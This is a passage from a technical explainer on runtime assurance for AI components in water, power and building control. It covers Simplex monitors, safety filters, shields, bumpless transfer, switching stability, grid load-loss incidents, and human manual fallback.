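This argument does not depend on the quality of the AI component, so a utility can retrain its network every month without repeating the proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress this advantage in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They add that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If the network triggers the monitor every hour, the system stays safe but the network is of no use.

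Safety depends entirely on the monitor and the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system is enough to break it. An AI component on the same computer could also delay the monitor by using too much processor time. Sha and colleagues deal with this by giving the safety software a higher priority. They also route all communication with the equipment through it, so that the other software cannot bypass it.

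At the water tank, the utility could run the network on a separate computer and put the monitor and the fallback in the PLC, which would have the only connection to the valve. If the utility relies on the monitor and fallback to prevent an overflow, they perform a safety function. Engineers then have to develop them to the SIL that the hazard requires, which they can do for thirty lines of PLC logic.

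### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the process safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of states that are acceptable now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

Suppose a treatment plant has a taller tank, which overflows at 10 metres. With the inlet fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 2 centimetres a second. The monitor checks the level every 5 seconds, and the fallback takes 45 seconds to close the inlet.

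1. While the inlet closes, the water can rise by another 45 × 2 = 90 centimetres. The recoverable region therefore ends at 9.1 metres.
2. Between two checks, the water can rise by 5 × 2 = 10 centimetres. A level just below 9 metres at one check can be almost 9.1 metres at the next.
3. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at any reading of 9 metres or more.

With the inlet fully open, it is already too late when the level reaches 9.5 metres, even though that level looks harmless on the operator's screen. Step 2 is a standard technique. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it as shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

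The 9-metre limit has no safety margin. If the level sensor can read 3 centimetres too low, the limit has to drop to 8.97 metres. A valve that closed in 20 seconds would allow a limit of 9.5 metres. The calculation assumes that water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the water rises by only 45 centimetres during the closure, and the limit could be 9.45 metres.

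In most processes the region depends on several quantities at once. Hobbs and colleagues consider an object approaching an obstacle. If it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2d. At 8 metres from the obstacle, it can stop in time from any speed up to 4 metres per second. For larger systems whose behaviour is close to linear, engineers can use a computer to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits and that the process never leaves while the fallback is in control. Foo notes that chemical plants often have no precise model, so their engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

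A monitor can also work without a map of the region. At each check, it simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now, and switches when the simulated rescue would barely succeed. The US Air Force's F-16 jets carry such a system. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up, and performs that maneuver when the predicted path meets the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, but the system recovered it. The unproven controller here was a person, but the method is the same for an AI.

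Simulating the rescue can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks at runtime that the fallback's commands are safe, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In the paper's case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The simulation has to be accurate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its errors tend to grow with the length of the rescue.

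Once the fallback takes over, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the level fell below 9 metres, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. Many designs therefore keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval. The changeover also has to be smooth.

### Ways of limiting single commands

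Engineers can let the AI component keep running and correct only the commands that exceed safe limits, which is less drastic than replacing the component after one bad command.

A fixed limit caps a command or its rate of change. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves in hotel air conditioning. Its software lets each valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last command the valve actually received. The limit has no learned parts, so retraining cannot loosen it.

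Fixed limits are easy to check, but they don't depend on the state of the process. An inlet that is 20% open is harmless when the tank's level is 3 metres but dangerous when it is 9.9 metres. A limit on the rate of change can even cause an accident. Under the hotel's rule, the tall tank's inlet would take 50 minutes to close from fully open, even when the AI component correctly commands it to shut. The limit on a tank's inlet should therefore apply only to opening.

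**Shields.** A shield checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one with a permitted one. It suits choices between separate actions, such as starting a pump or disconnecting a power line. At the tank, the shield might predict that starting a second supply pump would raise the level above 9 metres, and substitute "do nothing". It needs a model that predicts the effect of every action, and every state must have at least one safe action.

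**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function h measures how far the process is inside the region that engineers want to protect. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the region h is large, so a command may move the process quickly towards the edge. The closer the process gets, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge the right-hand side is zero and h may not fall any further, so a process that starts inside stays inside.

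For the tall tank, let h = 9 − L, where L is the level in metres. Then dh/dt is the negative of the rate of rise, so the rule becomes rate of rise ≤ α(9 − L). With α = 0.01 per second and nobody drawing water, the limits are as follows.

| Level | Fastest permitted rise | Widest permitted opening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m or below | 2 cm/s or more | 100% |
| 8 m | 1 cm/s | 50% |
| 8.9 m | 0.1 cm/s | 5% |
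| 9 m | 0 | Closed |

Engineers have to check that the valve can reduce the rate of rise as quickly as the permitted rate falls. If the valve closes at a steady speed, it can reduce the rate of rise by 2/45, or about 0.044, centimetres per second every second. The permitted rate never falls by more than 0.02 centimetres per second every second, so this valve is fast enough.

Such a filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI component proposed. At 8 metres, it would reduce a command of 70% to 50% and leave a command of 40% unchanged. Its corrections are gradual, whereas a Simplex switch is abrupt, but the filter needs equations for how fast the process responds to each command.

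*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests such filters for power grids, where they would act only when the frequency or the flow on a line approached its limit. One difficulty is that a filter in an inverter, the device that connects a battery or solar farm to the grid, relies on the frequency's rate of change, and calculating this directly from the measured frequency can amplify measurement noise.

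**Detectors of unfamiliar input.** The fourth method is a detector that compares the AI component's current input with its training data and disables the component, or alerts an operator, if they look too different. The simplest version checks whether each sensor reading is within its range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations. For example, a river may often be very cold and often very cloudy, yet never both at once in ten years of records. A better detector measures the distance from the current set of readings to the most similar set in the training data.

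Such a detector needs only representative records, not a model of the plant, but its result is correspondingly weak. Unfamiliar water may be easy to treat, and the network may misjudge familiar water. False alarms are also hard to avoid. If 1 in 1,000 normal readings looks unfamiliar and the detector checks once a minute, it will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. An alarm is a sensible reason to move to a fallback early, but a proof of safety cannot rely on the detector.

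| Method | Example at the tall tank | What engineers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | Closes the inlet at 9 metres | The fallback's recoverable region |
| Fixed limit | Never opens the inlet beyond 60% | Little to set it; the worst case to show that it is enough |
| Shield | Refuses to start a second pump | The effect of each possible action |
| Control barrier function | Narrows the inlet gradually above 7 metres | Equations for the rate at which the level responds |
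| Detector of unfamiliar input | Moves to PID control when the readings look strange | Nothing about the plant, but what the training data covered |

### Trials in buildings and on simulated grids

Heating and cooling systems are convenient for testing because a mistake usually causes discomfort without endangering lives. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a trial in an occupied house. It compared a learning controller with a conventional one that planned ahead using a model of the house, and a fixed layer blocked both from setting the thermostat below 17°C. The layer limited only the thermostat setting, so the house could still get cold if the heater broke.

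Ali and colleagues have connected their hotel controller to 104 units, but only in shadow mode, where its commands move no valves. There is therefore no record yet of their valve limit preventing violations, and they state that they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy use.

In simulation, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trained two networks to heat and cool a home. One broke the comfort limits 67% less than rule-based control, and an analysis after training certified that it would stay within them. The headline energy saving of 27.6% came from the other network, which the certificate does not cover.

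*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, explains why training alone is not enough. Designers often subtract points from the network's score for violations, which makes them rarer but does not guarantee that any single decision will stay within limits. A layer that moves each forbidden command to the nearest permitted one works better, but in an electrical example cited by the review, such a layer still left a voltage violation of about 1% of nominal. This was acceptable in operation, though a hard guarantee would have required a fallback.

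The most detailed figures on shields come from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a study of a simulated power grid. Malik trained a neural network to keep power lines from overloading. Before each action, a shield simulated the grid one step ahead and blocked the action if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. Malik also tested a two-level design, in which the network chose broad goals and a separate layer carried them out.

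| Small grid | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, network alone | 164 | 92% | None |
| Normal operation, with shield | 188 | 89% | Not stated |
| One line out, network alone | 50 | 121% | None |
| One line out, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| One line out, two-level design with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled survival after a line failed, and in normal operation the network's average score rose by about a third. But the lines still reached 114% of their limit, although the shield was supposed to veto anything above 98%. This is probably because the shield replaced every vetoed action with doing nothing, which leaves lines overloaded after a neighbouring line fails. The only other kind of action listed in Malik's appendix is disconnecting a line. A shield can stop an AI component from making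 a failure worse, but recovering from the failure requires a fallback that can take corrective action.

On a larger grid with no forced failure, the shield made little difference. The network alone survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 88%, and the full design reached 87% with 12.4 vetoes per run. Most of the improvement on the small grid also seems to come from the two-level design, because the shield there rarely intervened. The paper is inconsistent about what happens after a veto, describing a search for the nearest safe action in one place and no action in another. Its results are better evidence for the general idea of a shield than for any particular number.

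### An agent that may reboot the tanks

In these trials, a bad command was one that opened a valve too far or overloaded a line. An AI component may also have permissions that can interrupt the service even when it uses them as intended. For example, in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm to defend a small industrial network against hackers. The network has three supervisory computers and two PLCs, each running a water tank.

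The agent cannot observe the intruder, so every 30 seconds it estimates how far the attack has progressed from six counts of data packets. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's control process, or reset all the computers and both PLCs at once. A reset shuts the intruder out by rebooting the machine and changing its address and passwords. It also interrupts whatever the machine was doing, and the plant has to cope with that outage (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*).

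During training, the agent learned to minimise a total of penalty points.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An intruder has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per step |
| The agent resets a supervisory computer | 2 |
| The agent resets a tank's process | 3 |
| The agent resets everything | 12 |

In a working replica of the network, against three styles of attacker, the best version performed almost as well as an idealised agent that could see the whole attack. This is a good result for cyber defence, but the penalties can lead to unnecessary resets of the tanks' processes. A reset is penalised 3 points and a corrupted process 10, so an agent that considered only the next step would reset a process whenever it put the chance of corruption above 30%. At that threshold, seven out of ten resets would interrupt a process that was working normally.

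The penalty for a reset is also 3 at every water level. If a PLC takes a minute to restart and the inlet stays open, the water in the tall tank would rise from 5 metres to 6.2 metres at worst. Starting from 8.9 metres, the tank would overflow after 55 seconds. If the monitor and the fallback run in the same PLC, the reboot stops them too, just when they are needed. Resetting everything would expose both tanks to these effects at once.

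Le and Stadler acknowledge that their study does not consider operational safety, and they leave that and a test on industrial equipment to future work. Of the methods above, a shield could permit a reset only when the tank level is between 3 and 7 metres, close the inlet first, and restart one PLC at a time. Delay is also risky, because an intruder keeps control of the tank while the agent waits for a safe level. The overflow trip therefore has to run on separate hardware that neither the intruder nor the agent can reset.

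### Where the protection can fail

**Cautious limits can reduce the AI component's benefit.** The 9-metre rule leaves the top tenth of the tank unused, and in other processes the most profitable operating point may lie close to a limit. Foo reports that this matters less than expected, because a simple controller can usually stabilise the process over a wider range than a high-performance controller needs. Where it does matter, engineers can calculate more precisely the region in which the AI may operate. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) cites work that greatly enlarged the unproven controller's region by tracing which states can lead to danger.

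The 9-metre limit for the tall tank assumes a fully open inlet, but the limit could be higher if the monitor also read the valve's position. If the inlet is 10% open and the AI component starts opening it right after a check, the valve reaches only 21% in 5 seconds and can close again in under 10 seconds. The water rises by at most about 6 centimetres, so the AI component could safely stay in control up to about 9.9 metres.

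Operators may also switch off a system that intervenes needlessly. While the F-16 system was in development, a pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and set the system to act later than an alert pilot would.

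**The AI component and the monitor may share a faulty sensor.** If both use the same level sensor and it reads 1 metre too low, the monitor will close the inlet only when the water is already at the rim. Proving the monitor's logic correct does not prevent this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead of identical copies, so that they have fewer failures in common. At the tank, the monitor could use a pressure gauge at the bottom while the AI component uses an ultrasonic sensor at the top. The PLC can also check whether the readings make sense. For example, there is a fault somewhere if the inlet has been fully open for a minute, nobody is drawing water and the level reading has not changed.

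**The guarantee holds only if the model of the plant is correct.** Suppose corrosion slows the inlet valve, so that it takes 60 seconds to close instead of 45. The monitor still switches to the fallback at 9 metres, but the water may now reach 10.3 metres. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) acknowledges that the original Simplex design may not work after such damage. It adds a second monitor, which compares the plant's behaviour with the model's prediction and switches to the fallback when the difference grows too large. The fallback is also designed to tolerate some change in the plant.

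This helps only with damage of a kind and size that engineers allowed for in advance. Wang and colleagues also assume that sensors and actuators never fail, so their proof would not cover a corroded valve. The utility's best defence is to time the valve every month and lower the limit if the valve has slowed down.

Neighbouring controllers can also make a model wrong. If one tank's fallback closes its inlet, the pumps may push the extra water into a second tank, whose level then rises faster than its engineers assumed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on telecommunications, describes safety across several interacting controllers as substantially harder than safety for one.

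**Text from a language model has no simple safe range.** A monitor can check a value of 70% against a limit of 50%, but it has no such limit for an instruction like "flush the northern main tonight". One remedy is to restrict the LLM to outputs that conventional software can check, such as a setpoint in metres or a choice from ten approved procedures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the model proposes an action and the runtime assurance determines whether it can affect the equipment.

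Such checks can cover more than the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a high-level command would leave a car with enough of its budget to finish its journey. A command can fail this test even if every movement is safe. A waterworks could similarly check whether a proposed evening level would leave enough water for the morning peak.

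Advice that doesn't fit a fixed form is harder to check. A second language model could review it, but its judgement would also be probabilistic. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which has several reviewers vote on changes that agents propose to cloud systems, states that this limit remains for judgements about meaning. Someone at the waterworks therefore has to judge the advice. If an operator follows bad advice and opens a bypass valve by hand, the command never passes through the monitor. Only the overflow trip can then protect the road, and only if its shut-off valve also stops the flow through the bypass.

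## Handing control back without disturbing the process

Even a safe fallback can disturb the plant in the first minutes after it takes over. When control switches, the fallback's command often differs from the AI component's, and the equipment has to move from one to the other.

### A jump of 38 points

In the earlier example of the 5-metre tank on the hill, the AI component has held the inlet valve at 62% for several days. That inflow matches what the town draws, so the level stays at 2.8 metres. The PID controller still calculates a command from its own setpoint of 3 metres, but that command does not reach the valve.

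The present error of 0.2 metres contributes 20 percentage points, as before. If the accumulated term stood at 42 points when the AI component took over, both controllers had an output of 62% at that time. The level has stayed 0.2 metres below the setpoint since then. At a rate of 2.5 points per hour for each metre of error, the accumulated term gains half a point an hour and reaches 80 after 76 hours, which brings the PID controller's output to 100%. An operator who switches back to the PID controller now makes the valve command jump from 62% to 100%, although nothing about the tank has changed.

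The effect of the jump depends on the equipment. A motorised valve that takes 10 minutes for its full travel would spread those 38 points over nearly four minutes, while a dosing pump or the electronics of a grid battery would follow the new command almost at once.

The accumulated term can also make the tank overfill hours after an operator disables the AI component as a precaution. Control engineers call the term's runaway growth integral windup. If the program sets no upper limit, the term gains 12 points a day and stands at 402 after a month. The PID controller would then keep the inlet fully open until the level passed 6 metres, but the tank is only 5 metres deep. A fully open inlet adds 0.6 metres an hour and the town draws 62% of that, so the level would rise by about 0.23 metres an hour and reach the overflow trip at 4.5 metres about seven and a half hours after the transfer.

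### Tracking the live command

The remedy takes one line of PLC code. While the AI component is in control, the PLC overwrites the PID controller's accumulated term in every cycle:

accumulated term = live command − proportional term − derivative term

With a steady level, the derivative term is zero, so the accumulated term is 62 − 20 = 42. This keeps the idle controller's output at 62%, the same as the live command. If an operator switches to the idle controller, the valve stays where it is and then opens by about half a percentage point in the first hour. This is bumpless transfer, a change of controller that causes no jump in the command sent to the equipment.

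Many industrial controllers pull the accumulated term towards the right value instead of overwriting it, which keeps measurement noise out of the term. They divide the gap between the live command and the idle controller's output by a tracking time, and add the result to the term's normal rate of growth. At the tank, a tracking time of one minute would leave a gap of less than 0.01 points.

The PLC has to track the command the valve received, which may differ from the one the AI component proposed. If a safety filter cut a command of 70% to 50%, tracking the 70% would make the command jump by 20 percentage points when the PLC takes over. If the valve can stick, tracking its measured position is better still.

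Tracking makes the transfer smooth, but it also preserves a bad command. Suppose the AI component has fully opened the inlet with the water at 4.4 metres. The proportional term is −140 points, so the formula sets the accumulated term to 240 and the PID controller starts at 100% open. It would then close the valve far too slowly to keep the water below the trip level. Limiting the accumulated term to between 0 and 100 points solves both this problem and windup. At 2.8 metres the formula gives 42 points, which is within the limits, so the transfer is smooth. At 4.4 metres the term is limited to 100, so the output falls below zero and the valve closes. The command should jump like this when a monitor replaces the AI component because the process is close to danger.

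An AI component that only chooses setpoints needs a different precaution, because the PID controller has been operating the valve throughout. The scheduler, for example, lets the tank fall to 1.5 metres in the evening. If it fails at 10 p.m. and the PLC restores the setpoint of 3 metres in one step, the proportional term rises by 150 points and the inlet opens fully. Raising the setpoint by 0.4 metres an hour avoids this and still fills the tank by about 2 a.m., well before the morning peak.

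### Timers and ramps

If the AI component stops sending commands, no operator may be present to switch control over, so the PLC uses a loss-of-signal timer. The timer restarts whenever a new command arrives, and the PLC transfers control when it runs out. Each command needs a serial number or time stamp from the program that calculated it, so that the timer does not restart if a communications program keeps repeating the last command after the model has crashed.

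The timer must be long enough to tolerate lost messages but short enough that the process stays safe. Suppose the AI component sends a command every minute and the network loses 1% of messages at random. A timer that runs out after one missing message would transfer control unnecessarily about every 100 minutes. One that runs out after three missing messages in a row would do so about once in two years, or more often on a real network, where messages are lost in bursts. In three minutes, the water in this tank can rise by 3 centimetres, which is harmless, but in the tall tank that fills at 2 centimetres a second it can rise by 3.6 metres.

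A ramp limits how fast the command may change after a transfer. Engineers need one when tracking is impossible, for instance when the fallback is a fixed opening of 40%. At 5 percentage points a minute, the valve would take 4.4 minutes to move from 62% to 40%. As with the hotel valves, a ramp must never slow down a movement that safety requires.

Some designs instead blend the two commands, gradually shifting the weight from the AI component's to the fallback's. This works for a single valve if every opening between the two commanded positions is acceptable. Blending can fail badly when an intermediate command is unsafe. For example, if one controller steers a vehicle to the left of an obstacle and the other steers it to the right, averaging their commands steers it into the obstacle.

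### How two stable controllers can make an unstable system

A smooth transfer is not enough if transfers happen too often. Switching back and forth between two controllers, each perfectly stable alone, can make a process swing further and further from its target. The theory of switched systems has a standard example with two quantities, x and y, which should both be zero. They might be the deviations of a level and a flow from their targets. With time in seconds, the two controllers make them change at these rates:

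| Controller | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1x + y | −10x − 0.1y |
| B | −0.1x + 10y | −x − 0.1y |

Under either controller, the point (x, y) circles the target about once every two seconds and ends each turn 18% closer. The path is stretched, however. Under A it is about three times as tall as it is wide, and under B about three times as wide as it is tall. Each path therefore carries the point away from the target for part of every turn, before bringing it back. Switching every half second picks out the outward parts:

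| Time | x | y | Controller for the next half second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 s | 0 | −3 | B |
| 1 s | −9 | 0 | A |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 27 | B |

The deviation triples every half second. A monitor that switches whenever a measurement crosses a threshold also times its switches by the state of the process, so this timing is less contrived than it looks.

A minimum time between switches prevents the growth. In this example, a controller can enlarge the deviation by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.16, while the decay multiplies it by e^(−0.1t) over t seconds. The deviation therefore shrinks overall if t is greater than ln(3.16)/0.1, which is about 11.5 seconds. If each controller stays in charge for at least 12 seconds, the deviation dies away whatever the pattern of switching.

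Requiring a 12-second wait before the AI component can be replaced would defeat the purpose of a safety monitor, though. Engineers can instead apply the minimum running time only to the fallback, which can then take over at any moment. The fallback has to run long enough to offset the growth under both controllers, so its minimum doubles to about 23 seconds.

The other solution is to design the two controllers so that both always reduce the same measure of distance from the target. Switching between them then cannot increase that measure, whatever the pattern. This is easy to arrange for one tank and one valve but difficult for a neural network controlling twenty quantities at once, so a minimum time between switches is more practical there.

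### Fifteen hundred megawatts in July 2024

Many sites transferring at once can disturb a shared network, even if each transfer is perfect. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes such a case on the grid in the eastern United States. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, but the fault remained, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the utility's protection worked correctly each time.

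About 1,500 megawatts of demand then dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres, though the utility had disconnected none of them. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the grid voltage drops, and in many designs the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some owners had added a counter that moves the site to its backup supply after a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in a minute. The site then stays on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off and did not return for hours.

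Because generation exceeded demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. NERC judged neither rise dangerous, but warned that grid planners had always prepared for losing large power stations, not for losing this much demand at once.

The data centres used ordinary protection with fixed settings, and AI control did not cause the event. The protection kept the computers running, as the owners wanted. Power Magazine points out that none of the effects on the grid would appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. An owner reviewing that log would have seen a successful transfer.

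The six dips came in three pairs, so a counter set to a limit of three dips in 10 seconds, instead of three in a minute, would never have reached it. Anyone could have worked this out from the timing of the reconnection attempts, but the utility set that timing and the data-centre owners set the counters. NERC now advises grid operators to account for such loads when configuring automatic reconnection. It also wants agreements on how fast large loads may return, because a sudden return is as hard to balance as a sudden loss.

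The same region had a larger event two years later, on 22 July 2026. After a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid in Virginia, according to PJM, the grid operator there. The loss raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to leave. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of those preliminary figures. The second wave is more worrying because those sites reacted to the other sites' transfers. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

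Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write binding rules for such loads. The first rules are due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the requirement to stay connected through brief dips until 2027. NERC (2026) has found similar sudden reductions at crypto-mining sites.

### Fleets that share a model

AI components from one supplier could produce the same pattern more easily. The data centres in 2024 had different owners and several designs of backup supply, yet a common counting rule was enough to make most of them switch to backup at about the same time. Copies of one model with the same monitor version and timer setting have far more in common, and if the supplier's server fails, all their timers run out in the same minute.

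If one hosted model controls 100,000 home batteries, each charging at 5 kilowatts, and the fallback is to stop charging, a lost connection removes 500 megawatts of demand at once. Making each battery wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before it stops is safer, because demand then falls by about 50 megawatts a minute, which power stations can follow much more easily. The same random delay should apply when the model comes back.

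A random delay is acceptable only where waiting is harmless. An overheating battery has to stop immediately, so the supplier needs separate rules for a fault in one unit and for the loss of the shared service. The utility also has to know the size of the fleet, because a waterworks cannot learn from testing its own transfer that 42 others would draw on the same main at the same time.

Dependence on one supplier is already common in industry, even without AI. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey in which the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial security practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Only 10% said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year.

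### Handing over to a person

An operator who takes back control needs to understand the state of the process, and no formula can provide that understanding. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the rare emergencies that the automation cannot handle. Operators are then expected to do the hardest part of the job with the least practice. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Human monitoring is therefore a weak safeguard against rare AI errors.

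Good automatic control can also hide a growing fault. Suppose a main bursts below the tank. The AI component keeps the level at 2.8 metres by opening the inlet valve from 62% to 95%, so the operator's screen shows a steady level. Bumpless transfer would hand over the valve smoothly at 95%, leaving the operator with a process that looked normal but had almost no spare capacity. The handover display should therefore show how much the AI component has been compensating, for example by giving the valve opening beside its usual value for that hour.

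Air France flight 447 is a well-known example of a handover that went wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected without reliable speed readings. The aircraft was in cruise and still flyable, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

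The speed readings had recovered within about a minute. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the two co-pilots at the controls had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had no warning, an incomplete picture and little relevant practice. AI components that detect unfamiliar input would hand over control in similar circumstances, and strange readings confuse people too.

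Operators of industrial plants need longer to take over than a pilot gets. Bainbridge reported that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Driving experiments give more exact figures for a much simpler task. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car, with no emergency and no deadline. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. Half of those without another task responded within 5 seconds. A handover designed for the typical driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

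Experiments on simulated plants support the same conclusion, though they measure performance more than time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people supervise a simulated process with different amounts of automatic help in diagnosing and correcting faults. The help improved their work while it was available, but people who had used the most automated version had trouble going back to manual control once it was removed. Because this was a laboratory task, it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among operators with twenty years' experience in a waterworks.

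Without practice, some skills seem to fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact, even among those who seldom flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Waterworks staff would probably remember how to turn a valve by hand, but they might no longer know how far to turn it when the river is cold and cloudy, because a dosing model has been calculating that for them.

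### Manual operation beyond two days

In the same SANS survey, only 15% of practitioners said their critical operations were fully capable of running safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate survey, every responding security leader expected production to continue if the company's office network were completely compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual control for a time. Hinton cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not disclose how many leaders took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the research. Still, the practitioners' "don't know" is believable, because only 29% of organisations test their recovery plans every year and 16% have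 never formally tested them. Plant managers and front-line operators, who would do the manual work, have to attend only 58% of the drills that leaders described, while Zorz gives 83% for office IT security staff.

These figures concern the loss of the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing one AI component. If the tank's AI component fails, the PLC, the sensors and the operator's screen all remain. The survey is more relevant to an AI component that has replaced the operators' routine judgement across a plant, or to a cyberattack that removes the AI and the SCADA system together.

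Official guidance recommends preparing for far longer than 48 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to develop the ability to isolate vital OT from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. During that time, most automated processes that cross the boundary will have to be done by hand. The plant's internal automation may keep running, so isolation is less drastic than the manual operation in the SANS question.

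In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners published detailed instructions for isolating vital systems. An operator first decides how much service its most critical customers need, such as how many million gallons of water a day. It then prepares to disconnect in stages and writes down the trigger for each stage in advance. In the guide's fictional power company, remote workers lose access first, followed by staff on the premises who connect remotely. The third stage cuts every link between OT and other networks, and the last isolates the vital systems completely.

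The utility would lose a hosted AI model at the third stage of such a plan. A security decision would cut it off in the middle of a crisis, when staff were already taking over other work. Even a small frozen model inside the OT network would stop receiving any weather forecast it needed. The directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of only some of them may miss a dependency. A full test is also the most likely way to discover that a controller needs its supplier's cloud.

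CISA's American version of CI Fortify also covers switching to manual control if isolation fails and equipment stops working. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery. For an AI supplier, that would have to include making a product that either runs without the internet or hands over control without disturbing the process when the connection fails.

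### When a person is fast enough

Manual control works as a fallback only if a person can notice the problem, get to the controls, understand the situation and act before harm occurs. For the tank, suppose the network is down and the inlet is stuck on a command of 100%. The operator needs 10 minutes to notice, 40 to drive up the hill and 30 to work out what is going on, and the valve takes 10 minutes to close. If the town draws no water, the level can rise 90 centimetres in those 90 minutes. Manual control will therefore keep the water below the trip if the level starts below 3.6 metres, but above that the tank needs an automatic controller.

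If one failure affects 40 tanks, a single operator who spends half an hour on each needs 20 hours. A utility that gives all 40 the same AI component may therefore lose its manual fallback without changing anything at any one tank.

The length of manual operation matters as well as the speed of the handover. Keeping one person at the controls day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees once leave and sickness are included. A company staffing one such post at each of 43 treatment plants for three months would need about 215 people who know how to do the work.

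| Task of the AI component | Time before harm | Workable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of leaks | Days | Staff who check the night flows themselves |
| Setting chemical doses | Perhaps an hour | A simple dosing rule, then an experienced operator |
| Running the inlet of the tank on the hill | 50 minutes to several hours | The PID controller, then an operator |
| Running the inlet of the tall tank | A few minutes | Another automatic controller |
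| Balancing a power grid | Seconds | Another automatic controller |

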